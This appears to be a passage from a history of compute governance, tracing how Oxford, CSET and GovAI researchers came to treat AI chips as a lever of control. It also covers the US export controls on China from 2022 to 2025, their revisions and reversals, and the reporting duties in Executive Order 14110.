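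A government that exploits this concentration gives everyone else a reason to reduce their dependence on it. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) warned that anxiety about access to hardware might lead people to invest in methods that need less of it. Countries may also build their own chip industries. But ASML's machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival would probably need a long time to catch up. Sastry and colleagues accept that the concentration could eventually disappear.

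Even if all five claims are true, they show only that governments could control AI through compute, not that they should. Heim and colleagues write that "some things are better ungoverned." Monitoring could expose private or commercial information, and control over a scarce resource attracts companies that want to capture the regulator and officials who want more power. Heim and colleagues would leave small-scale computing alone and use compute controls only for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. Readers also have reason to suspect bias. In its summary of the 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, GovAI notes that several co-authors worked at OpenAI and calls such suspicion healthy.

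### Doubts at CSET

Some of the sharpest doubts about relying on compute came from CSET. In 2018 OpenAI had reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. In CSET's *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser asked how long that growth could continue. If it did, and the price of compute stayed the same, a single leading model would cost more than the annual output of the US economy by June 2026. If the price halved every two years, that point would be delayed only until May 2027.

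The supply of chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, though they thought this figure was too high. By the end of 2025, the trend would require all of those chips, in every data centre, to work on one model for three years. Engineers also had to coordinate the chips. A single copy of Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model, occupied 280 chips, which had to keep passing results to one another.

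They concluded that the trend was "likely to break soon", though they expected growth to slow rather than end abruptly. They advised the government to put more effort into education and visas for AI researchers, because skilled people could get more out of each chip. This was discouraging for anyone who wanted to govern AI through hardware, since controlling chips would give the government less influence if progress came to depend mainly on skilled people.

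The forecast of a slowdown was correct, and growth had already slowed. In *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Heim had recalculated the doubling time for 2012 to mid-2021 as 6.2 months. Even at that rate, compute nearly quadrupled every year. Lohn and Musser imagined a GPT-4 with a hundred times as many weights as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and estimated that training it would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Training on nearly the scale they had imagined arrived little more than a year after they wrote, so governments still had reason to watch compute.

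The paper came out in the year of the first chip controls, while former CSET researchers in the White House were preparing them. These officials were acting on a belief about compute that some of their old colleagues doubted, so the controls should not be treated as CSET's institutional view put into practice.

### Why a fixed limit loses its grip

Better algorithms pose a different problem, even if compute keeps growing, because they let developers reach the same capability with less of it. Lohn and Musser noted that by 2018 developers could match AlexNet's 2012 performance with one twenty-fifth of the original computation. That gain, about 1.7 times a year, looked small beside the 300,000-fold growth in compute over roughly the same period. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. The two figures cover different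 kinds of system, so they do not prove that progress has accelerated by that much, but the newer rate would make it much harder to govern AI through compute.

Suppose a government decides that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, and fixes its limit there. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then after t years a developer can reach the original danger level with

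10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ FLOP.

Ten thousand chips running continuously, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days.

| Years after the government sets the limit | FLOP needed for the original capability | Chips needed to reach it in 116 days | What a run at the limit would have needed in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 1,700 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
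| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 280 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 46 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

After three years the required compute has fallen by a factor of 6³, or 216. The limit now covers only models that would have needed at least 216 times the original threshold when the government set it. If the chips use as much power as the H100s in Sastry and colleagues' example, the run's power demand drops from about 13 megawatts to about 60 kilowatts, roughly what 50 American homes use. Inspectors are unlikely to detect that from the air. A company could also keep the 46 chips in a small office building, and smugglers could move them fairly easily.

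The result depends heavily on the rate. If the requirement fell only threefold a year, it would drop by a factor of 27 and the developer would still need about 370 chips. Either way, a government could try to keep up by lowering its limit every year, but it would then be supervising university groups and small companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

Heim and colleagues reply by distinguishing between relative and absolute capability. The leading developers can use the better algorithms too, and as long as more compute still brings better results, they have good reason to spend as much on it as before. If the largest training run begins at 10²⁶ FLOP and quadruples each year, it reaches 6.4 × 10²⁷ after three years, well above the old limit. The limit still covers the leaders, and it may cover more companies than it did at first as other developers' training runs pass it.

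A rule that always covers the leading developers largely addresses Dafoe's worry about a race. But a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen remains dangerous after someone else builds a better one, and a fixed compute limit addresses that kind of misuse for only a few years, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build such a model. The two dangers therefore need different rules when algorithms improve this fast, although early writers hoped to manage both with the same tool.

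### Who wrote about compute first

In 2016 the Obama White House published a report that attributed progress in machine learning to large amounts of data, better algorithms and more powerful computers. A companion research plan, which Matheny co-led, recommended better hardware for AI. In Hwang's reading, both documents presented computing power only as something that made progress possible, not as a means of control.

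In February 2018, an appendix to the *Malicious Use* report suggested monitoring hardware. In March, a paper by Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, made the general case for hardware as a point of control more directly. He argued that companies produce hardware in fewer places than software or data, that governments can monitor it more easily, and that its owners have fewer ways to evade the rules. He expected export controls and trade policy to play a significant role. He also considered a broader range of harms than most later writers did. He expected specialised chips to make surveillance and privacy problems worse, and he thought that methods such as simulation, which substitute compute for data, would favour the largest technology companies and might speed up the loss of jobs. He also saw that competition over chips could bring the United States and China into conflict.

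Sastry and colleagues, including Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, credit Hwang as "among the first" to recognise the importance of compute. Brundage and Avin had themselves led the *Malicious Use* report, whose appendix came out a month before Hwang's text. Neither text is likely to have prompted the other, since they appeared so close together.

OpenAI's analysis, published in May 2018, described compute as "unusually quantifiable" compared with algorithms and data, and called for foresight in policy because capabilities might increase quickly. OpenAI later added a recommendation that governments give more money to academic researchers, whose work was becoming expensive. The analysis proposed no controls on chips, but it provided a measured trend that others could use as a premise.

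Within months, in the August 2018 version of his agenda, Dafoe cited Hwang when he listed compute among the probable inputs to progress, along with talent, data, insight and money. He also cited OpenAI for the growth in training compute. He had finished a first draft in July 2017, so he may have been thinking about compute before either publication. He asked how far performance improves with more compute and how quickly a developer can buy it. The scaling-laws paper of 2020 answered much of the first question.

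Not all Oxford researchers were impressed by the trend. A blog post the following year, *On AI and Compute*, discusses responses to OpenAI by Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, both research fellows at FHI. In AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel objected that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects. If progress depends on how much compute a typical talented researcher can get, the trend is a relatively poor guide to the future. The objection has less force for a regulator, because a compute rule is meant to find the best-funded projects.

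Buchanan's 2020 CSET paper gave data, algorithms and computing power their usual collective name, the AI triad. The 2016 White House report and OpenAI's 2018 analysis had already grouped the three together. In Foreign Affairs that summer, Buchanan argued that American policy had neglected compute while paying enormous attention to the other two. China did well in data and had made notable progress in algorithms. He called cutting-edge compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations". Hwang had complained about the same neglect two years earlier, but as a problem for anyone studying AI's effects on society, while Buchanan was writing about compute as an advantage for one country over another.

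GovAI was using the term "compute governance" by June 2021, when Buchanan was already in the White House. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) lists projects that outside researchers might take up, with several grouped under the heading "Compute Governance ideas". One was about applying rules at cloud companies, and another was about China's access to advanced chips.

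That October, *Compute governance and conclusions* (Heim, 2021) made a case close to the 2024 argument, pointing out that compute takes up physical space, uses a lot of energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Heim reported that people in the field seemed to agree more about what to do with compute than about most subjects, and that they wanted to restrict less cautious developers' access to it.

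Heim did this work through a Stanford programme on existential risk, before he led work on compute at GovAI. One of his two mentors, Ashwin Acharya, worked at CSET. Heim took the idea that compute is unusually governable from Anderljung and Carlier, but he relied on Saif Khan of CSET for the supply chain. He recommended Khan's 2020 paper on AI chips as an introduction. So a good part of the work on compute that Heim later took to RAND had come from Washington.

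### Which way the idea travelled

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the turning point in his own thinking came between 2018 and 2020, and that the strongest technical signal was probably the scaling-laws paper by Amodei and others, many of whom later founded Anthropic. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and showed that large investments in compute produced more capable machines. Together, the two convinced him "and others heading to the Biden administration". He named Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins as members of a small White House group that shared this belief in 2021, although Khan may still have been at CSET then.

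Buchanan does not mention the Oxford programme. This is weak evidence, because the interviewer did not ask about it and he was recalling events several years later, with some pride in having been right. ChinaTalk introduces him as a former "Oxford quarterback", so he evidently spent time there, but nothing in the interview connects him with Dafoe's group. He says many of his colleagues had written about the theory in 2019 and 2020, which fits CSET's publications better than Oxford's.

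His account fits the documents in one important respect, because Dafoe had also drawn on OpenAI's research. Amodei co-wrote the 2018 analysis of compute, and Dafoe thanks him as one of the most important contributors to his agenda. Both documents also acknowledge Katja Grace, Geoffrey Irving and Michael Page. The belief that compute drives capability therefore seems to have reached Oxford and Washington separately, from a small group of researchers in and around OpenAI.

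After 2020, most of the ideas that can be traced moved from Washington to Oxford. Sastry and colleagues take the term "AI triad" from Buchanan, whom they cite. They also cite Khan on the efficiency of AI chips, and they include a 2023 text by Matheny, by then at RAND, among their sources for the claim that rules on deployment would not be enough. They use the American export controls as an example of what governments can already do with a concentrated supply chain. In 2021 Heim thought it somewhat likely that governments would tighten controls on exports of AI hardware and perhaps classify it as a weapon "within the next decades". By Buchanan's account, officials were already working on the controls, which they announced a year later. Given how uncertain Heim was, he is unlikely to have been supplying the White House with its plan.

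Oxford could still have contributed earlier. Flynn, whom Dafoe thanks in the agenda, or Toner could have brought the idea of monitoring hardware to CSET colleagues who later entered government. No document or testimony shows that either did. CSET would probably have studied chips anyway, since comparing countries' hardware was among its first projects.

The idea of controlling AI through computing power probably developed in both Oxford and Washington. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, and Hwang at MIT, were early to suggest that governments could monitor or control AI through its hardware. CSET researchers worked out who made the chips and what that meant for competition with China. GovAI then combined the two bodies of work, mostly after the White House had begun to act.

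## Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment

Washington's most ambitious use of compute as a point of control has been to keep it from China. On 7 October 2022 BIS announced that companies would need licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips, and that it would refuse most applications. Former CSET researchers helped design these controls. Less than four years earlier, CSET had advised BIS not to restrict AI chips, and members of the Oxford programme had warned that export controls could worsen rivalry over AI.

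### CSET's letter of January 2019

In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public whether to control exports of AI and other emerging technologies. Matheny (2019) replied on 10 January, just as CSET was starting up. He considered software, chips and chip-making equipment, and recommended controls only on the equipment.

He argued that controls on AI software would mostly do harm. American companies would lose revenue that paid for research, and foreign researchers would go elsewhere. BIS would also struggle to define AI software, so conscientious researchers would share too little while others exploited the ambiguity. He made an exception for products that authoritarian governments use for censorship and mass surveillance.

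Matheny opposed controls on AI chips because a country that cannot buy a product may learn to make it, which economists call import substitution. His example was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. After the US government stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, China built the machine with processors of its own design, and it was the fastest computer in the world for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Chinese industry gained about as much, along with experience. He added that most exported chips would never threaten anyone's security and that selling them preserved "options for future influence".

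Controls on equipment looked much more promising. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94 per cent of the world's chip-making machines. A single lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, cost $120 million, and a factory typically needed more than $10 billion worth of equipment. Such machines are large and fragile, so they would be hard to smuggle. Some controls already existed and had not led other countries to build substitutes.

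Matheny cited the Oxford programme's work once, using Jeffrey Ding's 2018 FHI report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* only to support a statement that China planned to spend billions of dollars on AI subsidies. The citation shows that CSET knew the programme's work, but not that CSET's advice came from it. Matheny also described a quite different danger from the one that worried Dafoe: that democracies might lose their lead in AI, rather than that a race would make everyone less safe.

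### The Oxford programme's objections

Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), all members of the Oxford programme, took up the same question that August in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, after the department had received 245 comments. They thought export controls had suited the Cold War, when American firms led the world in radar and aero-engines and depended on government money. AI companies, by contrast, sold worldwide and funded their own research. More than half of the leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign nationals, and controls that drove them away would strengthen the country's competitors.

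Their main historical example was the satellite industry. The American share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999, and they blamed the fall partly on a law that put communications satellites on the US list of munitions. But they dated the law to 1999, the last year of the decline, which weakens the example.

Their larger objection was political. They feared that excluding China would increase hostility and that a military race over AI could be terribly destructive. They preferred better science education, easier visas and close work with allies, and thought the United States might need to cooperate with China on safety research and technical standards. Their argument applied Dafoe's 2018 agenda to a decision officials were considering, but the policy they preferred differed from the one Washington later adopted.

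Leung and colleagues allowed one exception, for the equipment and expertise needed to design and produce AI processors. Matheny had singled out equipment seven months earlier, and both texts give the same reason, that the capability belonged to "a small number of democratic countries". Leung and colleagues thanked Flynn and Zwetsloot, who had ties to both Oxford and CSET, for comments on the draft. The exception may therefore have come to Oxford from CSET, although Flynn had worked in the Oxford programme first and could have taken the idea either way.

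### Equipment first

Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a CSET brief published in February 2020, expanded Matheny's letter and repeated much of it nearly word for word, including what seems to be a mistake. Both men date the ban on Intel's processors to 2016 and say that TaihuLight became the world's fastest computer less than a year and a half later. But the Obama administration restricted the sales in 2015, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, and TaihuLight took first place in June 2016. The shared error is good evidence that Flynn drew on Matheny's letter, but the brief and the letter both came from CSET, so it doesn't show a link to Oxford. Flynn did thank Jade Leung for her help, so at least one member of the Oxford programme discussed the subject with him.

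Flynn was clearer than Matheny that governments should restrict chip-making equipment before chips. He called AI chips "not yet a promising target" because China could still buy the machines to make its own. If Washington cut off chips first, Chinese companies would have a reason to build factories while they could still equip them. Without access to the equipment, they would have to keep buying chips from democratic countries, and later controls on chips might work.

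Flynn's stated goal was to keep China's AI industry reliant on democratic suppliers "into the foreseeable future", rather than to control chips for its own sake. He thought this reliance would limit how China developed and used AI. A government that stops selling the chips gives up much of this influence.

Saif Khan's 2019 paper, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified photolithography as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips with features of 45 nanometres or smaller. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines, so Washington would need help from both governments. Machines for depositing, etching and inspecting a chip's layers were secondary constraints, and American firms were strong in these. In its summary of the paper, CSET predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within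 ten years. CSET's later paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, still recommended keeping China dependent on imported advanced chips.

Matheny was a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended export controls on China in a 2021 report to Congress. Chris McGuire, the commission's director of research, joined the White House staff that year and worked with Chhabra on the controls.

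### What the October 2022 rule did

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips, equipment and the work of American citizens, residents and companies. BIS applied two tests to chips, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to reach a performance score of 4,800, where

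score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation.

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches the limit of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. By Nvidia's specifications, its A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule just covered it. The data-exchange test exempted video-game chips, which may calculate quickly but work alone, whereas training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

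An ordinary export control would have missed most of these chips, because factories in Taiwan make them. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods that foreigners make with American technology. Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a chip above the limits and orders it from a Taiwanese factory. Every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, as CSIS notes, so the finished chip falls under American law. The factory needs a BIS licence to send the chip to China, and it risks losing its supply of American machines if it ships without one. BIS wrote one version of this rule for AI chips and another for supercomputers. It applied a third to 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special licences.

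The limits on people went further than those on goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict what Americans do for foreign weapons programmes, even when none of the goods are American. The restriction normally applies only if the American knows about the weapons. BIS argued that China mixes its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that an engineer who services a machine there often cannot tell what its chips are for. BIS therefore required Americans to get a licence before helping any Chinese factory make chips beyond certain technical limits, whatever their purpose. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the limit was roughly the 16-nanometre or 14-nanometre generation. Intel had begun mass-producing these chips in 2014, while China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, did so only in 2022.

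BIS also restricted the machines for making such chips and the parts a Chinese company would need to build its own. It would normally refuse a licence, but would consider applications case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies.

| | AI software | AI chips | Chip-making equipment | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, January 2019 | Against most controls | Against controls for now | For controls | Democracies lose their lead in AI |
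| Leung and colleagues, August 2019 | Hard to control | No separate proposal | Controls could work | A destructive race between powers |
| Flynn, February 2020 | Against general controls | Against controls until equipment controls are in place | For controls, as a priority | Democracies lose their lead in AI |
| BIS rule, October 2022 | No general control | Licence, usually refused | Licence, usually refused | Chinese weapons and surveillance |

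### Why officials restricted the chips too

The equipment controls closely followed CSET's advice. *Walling Off China* (2025), The Wire China's reconstruction based on more than two dozen interviews, cites former officials who said the incoming team had instructions to start on equipment controls even before Biden took office. The team then extended the plan to AI chips.

Flynn's reasoning explains part of the change. After Nvidia disclosed in early September 2022 that it needed licences to sell its best chips to China, critics predicted, almost exactly as Matheny had in 2019, that the money from those sales would now go to Chinese chip designers, who would use it to catch up. CSIS accepted the argument but said the October rule dealt with the problem, because the designers would have nowhere to get advanced chips made.

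But the administration had only half met Flynn's condition. He wanted the equipment controls to come first, and the most important machines were Dutch and Japanese. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, called the decision to act alone a "down payment" while talks with the allies continued. The Netherlands and Japan did not agree to join until January 2023, and their restrictions remained looser than the American ones.

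Washington had also found a stronger legal tool since Matheny's letter. In 2019 the Trump administration put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. This had little effect, because suppliers argued that goods that never left American shores were not American exports. The following year the administration applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei and stopped TSMC from making the company's chips. McGuire told The Wire China that the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

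Officials' beliefs about compute had changed too. They told the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed them for a history of Biden's China policy, that the White House technology team assumed AI would improve exponentially with computing power, so small early restrictions would have large effects later. The team also thought China could soon match new chips by combining many old ones, so staying two generations ahead was no longer enough. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, called instead for "as large of a lead as possible". The scaling-laws paper and GPT-3, which had convinced Buchanan, both came out in 2020, the year after Matheny's letter.

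Matheny had cited the ban on Intel's processors as proof that China would make its own chips. By 2022, CSIS had pointed out that one of the ban's targets, China's National University of Defense Technology, had gone on building supercomputers with Intel chips bought through shell companies. An official could see the Chinese project that found a substitute as a reason not to restrict chips, or the university's evasion as a reason to ban sales to anyone in China.

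Treasury officials disagreed with the new approach. They expected China to catch up anyway and thought the United States would have more influence if China kept depending on American technology. Matheny had made much the same case in 2019, and his former CSET colleagues were now arguing against it. Neither Carnegie Endowment researchers nor Buchanan, in his ChinaTalk interview, explains how Matheny came to change his mind.

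The argument delayed the policy by nearly a year. White House staff had settled on their approach by the summer of 2021 and had a first plan by the end of it, and Biden approved the controls in early 2022. Nvidia was then preparing to produce a much faster chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by firing missiles into the waters around the island. Former officials say the missile launches helped settle the timing.

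### Weapons, surveillance and general AI

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule by pointing to what China was already doing with advanced chips. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), listed weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. The rule itself was more specific, citing uses such as the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and the surveillance of citizens.

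The Carnegie Endowment reports that some Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said the government had justified them by citing existing uses of chips, such as nuclear weapons work and cryptography, and that everything in this justification was true.

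Both accounts could be right, since a policy may have a sufficient public reason and a different private one. The technical details show that officials were thinking about AI and not only about simulating weapons. Scientists who simulate nuclear explosions generally use 64-bit arithmetic, and BIS used 64-bit operations in one of its definitions of a supercomputer. But its test for chips also counted the 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers use. The A100 exceeded the limit because of its 16-bit speed. Its 64-bit speed, at most 19.5 trillion operations per second, gives a score of only 1,248. An official who cared only about nuclear simulations would have had little reason to choose that test.

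This does not prove that general AI was the real motive, because many of the military and surveillance uses that BIS listed also rely on AI. Officials were also fairly open about the wider aim. At a public briefing six days after the announcement, BIS linked the rule to Sullivan's speech about the American lead, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

BIS also had a legal reason to cite military grounds. It restricted American engineers under a power over weapons programmes, so it had to connect advanced chips with weapons whatever its other aims. Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real aim was economic competition. But Ball did not work on the 2022 rule and was speaking against a ban on a weaker chip.

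The officials' private reason for the controls also differed from Dafoe's. They feared that China would reach general AI first, not that an American company might lose control of it, and they restricted Chinese buyers but not American laboratories. If they took the idea of controlling chips from early Oxford writing, they used it for a different purpose. But Leung and colleagues had advised against most such controls, and the documents link the policy much more closely to CSET than to that writing.

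### Could the controls have had another origin?

CSET's network is the most obvious explanation. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who co-wrote *Malicious Use*, called CSET and the National Security Commission the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. Several people who had written about the controls then joined the government and drafted them. Former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who brought the departments together, and one from the Commerce Department told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in".

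Yet the policy differed from the network's published advice, which was to restrict equipment and keep selling China most chips. A few staff members also could not have imposed it on their own. Sullivan backed them, the Pentagon worried that the Chinese military was catching up, and Biden, according to former officials, told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China. CSET's alumni are probably the reason the controls targeted equipment and started early, but their presence does not explain why the president was willing to risk a diplomatic crisis.

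The earlier measures against Huawei and SMIC are a better documented source for much of the mechanism of the 2022 controls. The Trump administration had used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Matheny's letter mentions existing controls on equipment. The Biden administration could have extended these measures without reading anything from Oxford or CSET, but until 2022 they applied to particular companies or machines, and no earlier measure had denied advanced AI chips to an entire country.

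The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already acting on concern about hypersonic weapons in April 2021, when it added seven Chinese organisations to the Entity List, among them the chip designer Phytium. In its October 2022 rule, BIS referred to that decision and said that computing facilities at such organisations were used to design hypersonic missiles, stealth technology and nuclear weapons. Concern about hypersonic weapons explains well why the 28 listed organisations were treated more strictly. It explains why BIS also cut off ordinary Chinese technology companies only when combined with the argument that military buyers would otherwise get chips through them.

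### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

Nvidia soon got around the chip limits by selling Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The A800 calculated just as fast, but it met only one of the two tests, so Nvidia did not need a licence to sell it. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test. It also began to consider performance density, a chip's performance score divided by its area, so that designers could not replace one large chip with several small ones, each below the limit. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he wished the government had used this measure from the start. The new rule also covered the foreign branches of Chinese companies and extended licence requirements to more than 40 other countries, to stop chips from reaching China through them.

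The departments had argued for months about where to set the limits. The Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip about as good as the A800, according to The Wire China, but the White House and the other departments refused.

The controls on equipment also had problems. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, well beyond the level at which BIS had hoped to hold Chinese factories. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC had used older lithography machines and printed each complicated pattern in several simpler steps. Chinese companies had also bought far more equipment than they immediately needed because they expected new restrictions. When ChinaTalk's interviewer told Buchanan that equipment exports to China had doubled after the controls began, Buchanan replied that a more aggressive government could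 have applied the foreign direct product rule to equipment at once, without waiting for the Dutch and Japanese.

In December 2024 BIS extended that rule to more equipment, though it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to an AI chip and supplies it with data. A fast processor wastes much of its speed if it has to wait for data. Only three companies supplied nearly all of this memory. BIS also dealt with the case of SMIC, which had connected an advanced factory to an older one with a bridge that carried silicon wafers between them. Equipment that SMIC could legally buy for the older factory could therefore help make advanced chips.

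Each revision made the policy harder to describe as a narrow military control. The administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies, but one former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment that the phrase meant too many things to too many people.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued a rule on "AI diffusion", which covered sales of advanced chips worldwide. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) had reported in December that the administration might cap such sales, especially those to Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Officials feared that Chinese companies would get chips through third countries or use large data centres there. A former official compared the plan to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers".

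That comparison recalls the 2018 appendix in which Brundage and colleagues proposed monitoring computing hardware as governments monitor nuclear material. The mechanism is similar, but Brundage and colleagues wanted to know where computing power was in case anyone misused it, while Biden's officials wanted to keep it with companies and countries they trusted. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Allen describes the Biden policy as the administration's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since October 2022.

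Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Pentagon, told The Wire China that selling more American chips abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, but selling fewer leaves more room for Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration gave more weight to lost sales. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, publicly demanded an end to the rule, and the Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025.

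### The H20 and the H200

The new administration also tightened some controls. In the spring of 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, and Nvidia reported a loss of $5.5 billion. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) objected that the restriction would speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, an argument Matheny had made before.

In May the administration restricted chip-design software in response to Chinese limits on rare earths, and in July it lifted that restriction as part of a trade arrangement. In August it allowed H20 sales to resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Biden's officials had always denied using export controls as economic leverage. Matt Axelrod, who had enforced the controls at BIS under Biden, noted that China had long accused the United States of using them that way.

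Meanwhile, the institutions behind the original policy were shrinking or closing. The administration closed the technology directorate of the National Security Council, where Chhabra had worked, and BIS lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who handled export policy and licences. The Wire China reported that decisions had moved to a few people around the president, whom Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could approach directly.

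Trump then considered allowing a slower version of Nvidia's next chip, the B300. Heim, at RAND, calculated that the B300 would be faster than an H100 even at half its normal performance. Khan said that unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because buyers could make up for lower speed by using more chips.

In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of another powerful chip, the H200. By Nvidia's specifications, it scores about 15,800 on the measure that BIS adopted in 2022, more than three times the original limit. The H20, which Nvidia had designed around the rules and the government had already let it sell, scores about 2,400. Allowing H200 sales meant abandoning the limit that those rules had set. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called the reversal "very significant".

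### Smuggling and Chinese chip production

The argument over keeping or dropping the controls had become partly about whether they were working. There is good evidence of smuggling. CSIS cites investigations that found single orders worth more than $100 million, some of them for complete servers. But Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, published a report on smuggling in March 2025, Nvidia asked within an hour to meet him, and then told him the same thing. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, although its critics cannot say precisely how many chips got through.

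China also obtained American chips without smuggling. The AI company DeepSeek reportedly used A100 chips from stocks that predated the controls to train a model it released in May 2024. It trained its better-known R1 model on H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally until October 2023, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. DeepSeek's success is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers no longer need American chips. It suggests instead that a loophole that lasted about a year was enough to supply a strong competitor.

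China's own factories were producing fewer chips than its developers wanted. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Chinese factories would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. At that rate, filling one million-chip data centre would take five years, even if the chips were as fast as Nvidia's. Sacks, by contrast, criticised Biden's officials for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. SMIC's 7-nanometre processor gives his view some support, because it showed that Chinese factories had already advanced further than BIS intended.

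Estimates of how far Chinese chips lag in quality vary. In December 2024, Axios put the best ones about five years behind. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, in which the conservative think tank American Compass argues for a complete ban, puts them at least one generation behind. In CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a critic of how Washington carried out the controls still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that China would have built the first million-chip cluster without them. Nobody can test that claim, but China's chip shortage makes it plausible.

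AI chips were also scarce outside China because demand had outgrown what factories could supply, and in May 2026 CNAS (2026) argued that every chip sold to China was one fewer for American companies and their allies. In 2019 Matheny had worried that American companies would lose the revenue from foreign sales. This commercial objection to restricting chips is much weaker if factories can sell everything they make, because a company that loses a Chinese customer can find another. Import substitution remains a danger, because Chinese manufacturers still gain a protected market when American suppliers leave.

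## Compute thresholds and the duty to report training runs

The export controls restricted Chinese buyers and the companies that supplied them. A year later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 required American AI developers to report very large training runs to the government, and required owners of very large computing clusters to disclose where the clusters were. Developers that had filed their reports could still train and release their models. RAND staff contributed to the order, and RAND's president had proposed a similar duty to Congress some months earlier.

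### Who had to report, and what

Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Commerce Secretary had 90 days to put the duty into effect. It covered companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, and companies that had shown they intended to. They had to keep the government informed of:

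- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

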